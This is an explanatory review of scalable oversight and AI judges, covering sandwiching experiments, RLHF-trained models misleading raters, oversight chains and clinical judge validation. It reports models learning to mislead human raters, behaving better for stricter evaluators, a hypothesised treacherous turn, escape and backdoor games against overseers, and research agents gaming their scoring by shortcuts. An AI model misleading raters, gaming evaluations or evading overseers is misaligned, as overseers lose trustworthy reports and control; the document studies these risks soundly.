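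The researchers behind *Confirmation bias* are careful about what their null results mean. They tested simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and did not try debates of several rounds or expert judges. They consider the results a weak guide to the promise of scalable oversight in general, but recommend that researchers test any method in three ways:

- Does it still work when raters already expect the model to be right? Researchers can test this by showing raters the system's answer first.
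- Does it beat the deference baseline?
- Does it keep working as the problems get harder and the models more capable?

They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with a leading model that just argued for its preferred answer. The debates that Carro and colleagues later tested don't provide such a result, because people would have done much better by accepting GPT-5.2's answers.

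### Whether the experts were right

An expert's mistake can make a method look better than it is, because non-experts who learn to reproduce the mistake are marked correct. The clinicians who checked FindTheFlaws disagreed with its answer key so often that such mistakes are a serious possibility in medicine.

One commenter under Cotra's post doubted that medical advice was a hard enough test, because people largely agree on how to judge it. The cancer boards and the HealthBench physicians disagreed more than this implies. The commenter also worried about moral questions, where people may disagree without either side being mistaken. If crowd workers mostly oppose abortion and the chosen experts mostly support access to it, a method that makes the workers' judgements match the experts' has not corrected an error. A patient's preference between treatments isn't an error to correct either.

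Breaking a hard task into smaller ones doesn't remove the difficulty of judging it. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current oversight methods assume that one person can judge each small task clearly and correctly, but experts are likely to go on disagreeing about some of them. In a treatment plan, for example, someone still has to decide how much weight to give a small trial in younger patients. Breaking up the task helps if these remaining judgements are easier than the original one. The paper, which is about AI alignment research, leaves open how often they are.

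### A gap that nobody has crossed

The non-experts in these experiments lacked something that other people had, such as medical training or time to read a story. If a system is better than every expert, nobody may have the missing knowledge. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which probably plays moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good. The final score in Go still shows who won, but many treatment decisions have no such test.

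Cotra nevertheless thinks that a method could carry over. If the same tools help people of several ability levels in several fields, without any of the experts' own knowledge built in, she sees no particular reason why they should stop working just as a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Researchers could then do most of the development while experts can still check it. This seems reasonable for a small step, but it is less reassuring for a system far ahead of the experts.

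Yudkowsky replied that the future system might understand human psychology well enough to manipulate its raters. Developers might also optimise it much harder than the system in the experiment, and it might work in conditions unlike those of the test, partly because its own actions had changed them. He still saw some use in the experiments, but wanted researchers to list the experimental conditions that the method might depend on.

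Some evidence suggests that the size of the gap between overseer and system matters. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In every game, the overseers succeeded less often as the other model became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in Elo, a strength rating borrowed from chess.

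A result at one gap between raters and system is therefore weak evidence about a much larger gap. Experiments at increasing gaps are more useful because they show how quickly a method gets worse as the gap widens, though the changes Yudkowsky describes could still break the trend. Some researchers hope to avoid a large gap by using a chain of models, each checking one that is only slightly stronger.

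### Behaviour when nobody can check

A system might also give worse answers when people cannot test it. The extreme case is the "treacherous turn", in which a model with harmful goals behaves well during training because it can detect that it is being trained, and acts on those goals later. A sandwiching experiment might not reveal such a model, since the experts would see only its good behaviour.

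Cotra accepts that this is a weakness and is very uncertain how much sandwiching would help with it, but she replies that few other kinds of research tackle the problem directly. She also expects milder deception to appear first, so researchers already working on these experiments could study it while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm. She thinks much of the danger comes from more ordinary failures. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they don't make it more likely that a system will behave the same way when nobody can check it.

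Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have put more effort into finding out what goes on inside a model. Yudkowsky thought this might provide a few warning signs, although a capable enough system could learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Hubinger doubted that a project on medical advice would teach researchers much about alignment, because much of the work would be specific to medicine. He preferred asking them to make models give honest answers. Cotra replied that researchers might then work on errors people can easily notice, and not on cases where the model has knowledge that people lack. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more favourable to her proposal, but still expected much of the effort to go into product engineering.

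A model can behave differently for different evaluators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained models on examples with labels that described how strict the evaluator was. The models agreed with a false answer 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, but the rate rose again when a label implied a more permissive evaluator. The researchers deliberately trained this dependence, and three of their nine training runs failed to produce it, so we can't conclude that models develop it on their own. Still, a model can score well in front of experts and give worse answers elsewhere.

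### Training on approval

A model can mislead its raters without having hidden goals. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly, even if those answers are wrong.

One commenter on Cotra's post argued that a project judged entirely by human feedback would be useless or harmful, because it would select answers that look good without being good. Such projects might produce the most impressive demonstrations, since the training rewards looking good. The commenter liked sandwiching for addressing this problem, but only if the experts and their data play no part in training.

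Cotra agreed that looking good without being good is a major problem, and said she should have put more stress on excluding experts. Keeping experts out of training separates their final check from the ratings that the model has learned to satisfy. That check works only if the experts can recognize the flaws in answers that fool the non-experts.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this effect, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer and argue about QuALITY questions and another to write programs. They asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which. The 35 people who judged the QuALITY answers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each program.

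| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, model trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, model trained on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more often. On programs, the student raters' sensitivity fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a student had written. On QuALITY, the model's invented evidence became more convincing.

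Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the original study's code had cut the QuALITY stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was given no story at all. Because the model in training could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, training could reward little except persuasive argument.

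When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general user preferences, with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories are therefore not the whole explanation. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings or the other two kinds of training, and would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect on programs.

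Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly shortens texts, and that hiding the story simulates raters who have no time to read it.

Neither side disputes that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but it remains uncertain how often standard training has this effect and how large it is. Wen's experiment partly resembles the case of a system above every expert, because the source of the reward, like a weaker rater, could not tell right answers from wrong ones. But the model usually could not find the right answer either, whereas a better system could. Neither experiment tested a model that had the full story against a reward model that did not, which would be the closest comparison.

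*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why raters might be fooled even when they have some relevant knowledge. In its mathematical model, an evaluator compares two answers and rewards the one she thinks is better informed. A system that doesn't know the answer does best by giving a moderate one, which is more likely to fit her beliefs. Her best defence is to favour the more extreme answer when both fit her beliefs. In the angioedema case, "allergic reaction" would be the safe guess, and the three physicians did the opposite of what the paper recommends.

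### Passing and failing a sandwiching test

If people beat the deference baseline and do more than answer questions they already knew the answers to, the result still shows that a method can help them overcome a known gap with a particular model. Researchers can also find problems such as false trust while experts can still correct the mistakes. To conclude that the method will work for a system above every expert, researchers need the other premises as well.

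A negative result carries over to stronger systems with fewer assumptions than a positive one. If a method fails when the gap is small, the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and the answers are known, it will probably also fail under harder conditions. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on a future system, and that methods that would work there pass a sandwiching test 90% of the time, while methods that would fail there still pass 60% of the time because the test is easier. A pass then raises the chance to only 39%, while a failure lowers it to about 10%.

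A failed sandwiching experiment can still be misleading if the raters had poor help. In *Confirmation bias*, GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote the research questions, and fewer than half pointed in a useful direction. A current model would probably write better questions, but its wrong answers would probably also be harder to detect. Only repeating the experiment with current models and harder questions could show which effect matters more.

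## Using an intermediate model as the judge

An evaluator can use a model of intermediate ability to judge a stronger system. People first test the judge on cases they can settle, and the judge then grades the stronger system on cases they cannot. This design is easy to confuse with a sandwiching experiment, in which people supervise the intermediate model themselves to test a way of helping people supervise. When the intermediate model does the grading, people need to know whether they can rely on it.

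Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate a tool's advice on patients with swelling. In 300 past cases, a blood test later settled the diagnosis. The hospital has an AI judge mark the tool's answers to these cases and compares its verdicts with the test results. If the judge does well, it goes on to mark the tool's advice on thousands of other patients, including some who may have the rarer form of angioedema that the blood test misses. Nobody can check most of those verdicts, so the hospital is relying on four assumptions:

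1. The judge detects the tool's errors better than the physicians do.
2. Its accuracy on cases that people can settle predicts its accuracy on cases that they cannot.
3. Its errors differ from the tool's.
4. People would notice if any of this were false.

A judge can detect errors better than the physicians even if it diagnoses less well than the tool, because checking a diagnosis is sometimes easier than making one. But the hospital can confirm this only with a reference standard more accurate than the physicians' own opinions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing tests of AI judges mostly measure agreement with human preferences, although more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

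The step from cases people can settle to cases they can't is harder to justify, because the settled cases tend to be easier and their errors easier to see. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about judges trained specially for marking, since standard evaluations don't test whether such a judge will still work on newer models' answers or on new questions.

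The hospital can reduce how far it has to extrapolate by testing the judge on cases that physicians misdiagnosed and a blood test later settled. It can also sort these cases by how many physicians got them wrong. If the judge catches 90% of errors in the easiest third, 80% in the middle third and 70% in the hardest, nobody should expect it to catch 90% of errors in even harder cases. Even so, diseases with a reliable test may differ from diseases without one in ways that affect the judge.

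### An audit of 1,000 answers

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are unsafe. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 24 of the unsafe answers and 48 of the 960 safe ones. In total, it flags 72 answers and passes 928, of which 16 are unsafe.

Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a judge cannot refer failures it does not detect, so they recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the answers it passed, without seeing its verdicts. If physicians recognise half of the unsafe answers they read, each passed answer they review has a 0.86% chance of revealing a problem (16/928 × 0.5). If they review 100, the chance that they find no problems is about 42% (0.9914¹⁰⁰). They would have to review more than 300 to bring that chance below 5%.

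Finding nothing in the audit is weak evidence that the judge works. If the judge had passed all 1,000 answers, the same audit would still find nothing about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make the auditors better. On average, they would estimate eight unsafe passes, half the true number. If they had the same blind spots as the judge, they could read all 928 passes and find none of the unsafe ones.

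Letting the physicians make the final decision on flagged answers can also do harm. If they again recognise only half of the unsafe answers, they will release 12 of the 24 that the judge caught. In total, 28 unsafe answers will get through, compared with 20 if the physicians had read all 1,000 answers without the judge. They might do better if the judge explained each flag, but a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *Confirmation bias*, found that when an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with it typically did worse than the system alone.

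The judge's misses matter more when developers use its scores to choose between versions of the tool. Suppose a new version gives 50 unsafe answers instead of 40, but of a kind that the judge catches only 30% of the time. The judge flags 15 of the 50, compared with 24 of the old version's 40, so the more dangerous version looks safer. Abou Mrad and colleagues want assessors independent of the judge to compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development.

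### When the judge and the system make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

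Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, or because the answer key contains mistakes, in which case good models will agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. But when a judge's errors are real, they have the same effect whatever made the models agree.

Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 questions and a judge on 80, and both are wrong on eight. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, so the judge passes 4.8 of the system's ten errors on average, and its sensitivity to errors is 52%. It also rejects 12 correct answers because the judge's own answers are wrong. The system therefore scores about 83% instead of 90%, even though the judge misses almost half of its errors.

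Kim and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in model judges, each of which overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A low score from a weaker judge therefore doesn't prove that the judge is strict about the errors that matter.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

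Goel and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing how often two models gave the same answer with how often they would have done so if they were just as accurate but made independent errors. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. The remaining correlations, between 0.35 and 0.65, don't prove that the resemblance caused the higher scores.

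In a separate analysis of 130 models, errors became more alike as the models became more accurate. This makes it harder to choose a judge, because a stronger model will probably detect more errors but may also share more of the system's remaining errors. An evaluator can measure the overlap beforehand on questions with known answers, and might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker judge whose mistakes differ from the system's.

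### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above those of other models. One cause is that the model makes the same error when it answers a question and when it marks the answer. A model that recommends allergy treatment for hereditary angioedema will probably also approve that treatment when it marks its own answer.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified. But on the questions they got wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to favour their own incorrect answer. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this problem.

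Without known answers, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model that prefers its own answers is right to do so. The usual precaution is to use a different model as the judge. This helps, but Kim and colleagues found that some judges also greatly overrated other models from the same company, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may favour any model whose errors are similar to its own.

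### Why a jury can keep a common error

Evaluators often combine several judges into a jury and take a majority vote. If most of the judges make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong, just as it would be on a panel of physicians.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel of nine models was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

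Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But picking the best judge also requires known answers. The correct labels in this study were the majority views of 100 people on sentences that can be ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may come from reading the sentences differently but consistently.

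Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, a different type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters.

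Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that discussion may lead judges to converge on a wrong verdict, and that giving every judge the same reference answer could spread one mistake to all of them.

### How much human marking a judge saves

The hospital still needs some answers marked by people who can tell good from bad. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how many of these marks a judge can replace when the aim is to estimate a system's accuracy. They considered methods that combine a small random sample of true marks with any number of a judge's marks, as the random audit in Ameur's study did.

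The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With the judge's help, n true marks are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers. The judge can then at most double the effective number of true marks, however many answers it grades.

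The gain is often smaller. The table applies their formula to a judge that passes 90% of good answers and flags 90% of bad ones.

| System's accuracy | Value of 100 true marks with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 278 marks |
| 90% | 164 marks |
| 95% | 134 marks |
| 99% | 107 marks |

The same judge is nearly useless for measuring a system that is right 99% of the time. It flags about 11% of that system's answers as wrong, and more than 90% of those flags are false alarms.

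Dorner and colleagues found in experiments on two benchmarks that yes/no verdicts from leading models cut the number of true marks needed by half or more only when the model being marked was much weaker than the judge. A judge that agrees closely with experts may not reduce that number at all, because when errors are rare, even a judge that passes every answer agrees with experts most of the time.

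Using the judge's marks without correction can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 100 yes/no questions, and two systems are also right on those 85. Of the other 15, the first system gets five right and the second gets ten. Because the judge marks correct answers to those 15 questions as wrong, it gives the first system 95 marks and the second 90, although the second is more accurate.

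The limit also applies to human raters. If the majority verdict of general physicians is less accurate than a tool, their marks, however many, can at best double the value of the specialists' marks. The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge that spots errors better than the system does. Even where the limit applies, a judge can catch individual errors, as in the 1,000-answer example, where it found 24 unsafe answers.

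### Longer chains

If a judge is too weak to check a system, evaluators could add intermediate models between them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. The chain works only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

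Adding steps makes each check easier but creates more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues treat each check as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it. They rate skill in Elo points, so that if the evader is d points ahead, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

As an illustration, suppose the final system is 800 points above the trusted model in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading. The best number of steps depends on who has the advantage when overseer and evader have equal general ability:

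| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Neither has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | Below 0.1% |

In this example, a longer chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading when the overseer and the model it oversees are equally capable. Even then, the chain fails two times out of three at its best length.

Engels and colleagues then used the results of their four games to calculate the best chain for a 400-point gap in general ability. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, where a 400-point lead means users are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

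| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. All four rates fall further as the gap grows, even with the best chain.

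These figures are extrapolations, because the researchers tested single checks, not a whole chain. Multiplying the steps also assumes they are independent. If every model in the chain had the same blind spot, failures would tend to occur together, and the evaluator could learn little about that blind spot at one step from success at the step before.

The figures also don't predict how well a judge would mark a decision-support tool, because the researchers instructed the stronger models to defeat the overseer. An ordinary tool has no such instruction, and its mistakes may be much easier to find than a deliberately hidden flaw. The results are more useful for assessing the risk Yudkowsky raised, that a system might manipulate the people or models checking it.

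### Training through intermediate models

Each model in a chain can also help train the next. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained larger models on labels from small models, including the mistaken labels. They hoped the larger models would draw on what they already knew and outperform their supervisors. A model trained this way could then label examples for the next one or act as its judge.

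As in sandwiching, the measure of success was the share of the gap closed between the small model's accuracy and the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when it learned from labels produced by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the larger models usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

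Burns and colleagues then tried the chain, known as bootstrapping, with two models between the smallest and the largest in size. It clearly helped on chess puzzles, where going directly from a small model to a much larger one had worked badly. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences. In those two settings, a larger difference in model size had not reduced the share of the performance gap that was closed, so smaller steps could help less.

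Rewarding the larger model for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels, worked better on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Larger models still learned some of their supervisors' errors. In some cases, accuracy rose early in training and then fell as the model began to copy mistakes, and the researchers needed correct labels to find the best point to stop. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the larger models imitated the smaller models' errors, because future models will have learned a lot about how people behave.

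Later work gives some support for small steps. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tested a different training method, found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that a supervisor must be accurate on new cases and well calibrated. Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more when its errors differed from its supervisor's, because the supervisor could then teach it something new. If errors become more alike as models improve, later steps in a chain may bring smaller gains.

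In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, search for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and closed 23% of the gap in predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one method at that scale and used simple scoring, so the failure may not be general.

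The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the weak supervisor's labels. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers found and disqualified these entries.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against correct labels. From the scores, the agents could learn which ideas worked, and the researchers could measure the gains. Nobody could build such a server for questions where the system is better than every expert and no outcome will reveal the answer.

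## How well AI judges of clinical answers match clinicians

Many studies of clinical AI rely on AI judges that nobody has checked thoroughly. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of them, no human expert validated the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts. Where researchers have compared judges with clinicians, the results range from close agreement to judges that passed nearly every dangerous answer. Both the judges and the tasks varied, and the differences between tasks seem to explain much of this range.

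### Close matches

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results. It uses 1,285 exchanges between patients of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians reviewed each exchange separately and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They sorted the exchanges into four classes by whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly.

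The judge's classification matched the physicians' in 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.852). It flagged 322 of the 357 bad answers (90.2%) and passed 878 of the 928 good ones (94.6%).

The judge had a narrow task. Its prompt set out the physicians' own rules as a decision tree, and it could check answers against the hospital's approved educational material. In some of the bad answers, the assistant had found no information to give, which is presumably easier to spot than a wrong dose. The judge and the assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have shared some errors.

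Bad answers also made up more than a quarter of the total. If only 1% had been bad and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about six in seven of its flags would have been false alarms.

AI judges have also agreed well with clinicians when scoring summaries of patient records. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), reports that Croxford and colleagues had an OpenAI model score summaries on a nine-part rubric covering qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.818. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* reports that a group of models working together did no better than the best single judge.

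VeriFact, another system in the review, splits a hospital summary into separate statements and looks for each one in the patient's record. It matched the clinicians' verdict on 92.7% of sentences. Clinicians had spent 1,618 hours labelling the 13,290 statements in the study, so the system could save a lot of time. VeriFact often marked statements in doctors' own summaries as unsupported because the doctors had mentioned details missing from the record.

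The evidence for MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, is more limited. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a jury of three models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The comparison used only 56 answers from two of the 13 tests with free-text answers, so the 0.04 difference means little. BERTScore, an older metric that compares a text with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.44 with clinicians.

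An AI judge can agree with the majority verdict of a group of clinicians more often than the clinicians agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three clinicians are each right 85% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 74.5% of cases. A judge that is also right 85% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with their majority verdict on 80.7%, because the majority is right more often than any one clinician. A fair comparison would test whether the judge agrees with the majority verdict more often than another clinician who had no part in it.

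*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 patients from their records. A jury of three models then compared the diagnoses of ten AI systems with the panels' and scored each AI diagnosis from 1 to 5, in more than 10,000 evaluations. The panels had scored one AI diagnosis per patient themselves, and a second human panel re-scored 30 of these.

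The jury's diagnosis scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second panel. The difference in weighted kappa was much smaller (0.44 against 0.41), and the sample was small (30 cases). These results are still good evidence that a jury can replace a second panel for the specific task of comparing a system's diagnosis with one that specialists have already made.

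### What a rubric changes

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) tested how lacking a rubric affects an AI judge's scores. Four models recommended drug treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, sometimes with reference documents. The same four models then scored all the recommendations from 0 to 100, once from their own knowledge and once with a rubric for each patient. The rubrics followed the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, and three senior diabetologists had checked them.

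The average scores on all seven treatment questions were between 74 and 78 when the judge had no rubric, and between 27 and 66 when it had one. The gap in scores between recommendations made with and without the documents was 1.76 to 5.10 times larger with a rubric. A developer who used the scores given without a rubric might have concluded that the documents made little difference.

The experiment included 82,944 rating sessions but covered only 16 patients and 128 sets of recommendations. Scores were also more spread out with a rubric, so the judges' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones probably improved less than the gaps suggest. If the rubrics contained the same guidance as the documents, they would favour the systems that had read the documents. The study shows that a rubric makes judges more discriminating, but it does not show whether their scores are right, because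 Baek and colleagues did not compare them with clinicians' scores.

Rubrics also help judges agree on how serious an error is. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts in medical consultations without written criteria, and the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.177. A different pair of models, grading a different set of facts with a written rubric, reached 0.662. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to other findings. They gave the expected grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

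### Lenient judges and dangerous answers

A judge may agree with clinicians on what matters and still be too generous. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A careful system should notice that information is missing or ask for it, rather than answer confidently anyway. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians then decided whether 50 of the resulting answers were cautious enough.

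The judges approved 66% to 84% of the answers. One clinician approved 52% and the other approved 70%, which is within the judges' range, so how lenient the judges were depends on which clinician is right.

Some test questions were flawed because the deletion had left a question that could still be answered or a task that was not clinical. Among the 28 answers to sound questions, the gap between the judges and the human majority was 29 percentage points instead of 21. Afrasyab, a physician, decided which questions were sound and was also one of the three people in that majority.

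Other judges have been too strict. The jury in Johannesburg scored diagnoses about one point lower than the specialists did. Evaluators can correct this if the judge ranks the answers correctly. Bassett and colleagues used 330 of the panels' scores to match each jury score to a panel score. This removed the average difference but squeezed the scores together near the top of the scale, and the difference between the best and worst performers shrank from 29% to 13%.

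An AI judge that ranks answers in the right order may still be unreliable at deciding which ones pass. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study by Gershon and colleagues of a decision-support system for children's medicine. The AI judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. But when they had to give a pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of at most 11% for detecting unsafe answers.

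This may be because the judges set the pass mark too low. A judge might correctly score safe answers (4 or 5) above unsafe ones (3), but then pass everything above 2. If so, evaluators should ask for scores and set the pass mark themselves, using answers that clinicians have labelled. Combining judges would not have helped much, since panels of models agreed with the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

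Overall agreement with experts is a poor guide to which AI judge catches the most errors. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six openly available models on German hospital texts. In one task, the judges looked for clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients and caught between 13% and 90% of them, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, presumably because it also raised many false alarms.

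### Omissions

Moving the pass mark doesn't help if the judge gives good and bad answers the same scores. Fox and colleagues found that their judges could barely tell a clinical note with a missing fact from the intact version, and in practice a judge has no intact version to compare. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs that gave yes/no verdicts flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

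Fox and colleagues tried rewording the prompt, asking eight times and having software search for a better prompt within the same limits on reasoning. None of this made the judges usable. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking each one against the note worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best design that gave an overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
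| Facts listed and checked in several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed most omissions, and both fact-checking methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact in another section. People may not do much better. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, although they were reviewing messages to patients instead of notes.

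Omissions matter in decision support as well as in notes. *Don't ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes a study of AI recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave advice that could cause serious harm, and 76% of this harmful advice involved omissions. A judge that missed every omission but caught 90% of the other harmful advice would catch about 22% of the total.

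A few studies report good agreement on omissions, but their measures can hide disagreement. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a judge and clinicians agreed about omissions in 26 of 30 assessments of AI-written case reports. Scores within two points on a ten-point scale counted as agreement, so a judge that gave every report an 8 would count as agreeing with any clinician whose scores stayed between 6 and 10.

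An AI judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of answers to patients in which AI judges and clinicians sometimes both called an answer incomplete but rarely identified the same omission. Evaluators should therefore have the judge list what is missing, and compare its reasons as well as its verdicts with the clinicians'.

### Which tasks suit an AI judge

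AI judges have done best when they had something reliable to compare the answer with. The surgery assistant's judge had approved guidance, VeriFact had the patient's record, and the Johannesburg jury had the specialists' diagnosis. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the judge had the correct diagnosis and only had to decide whether the system's diagnosis meant the same disease. It agreed with the consensus of senior physicians in 100% of cases.

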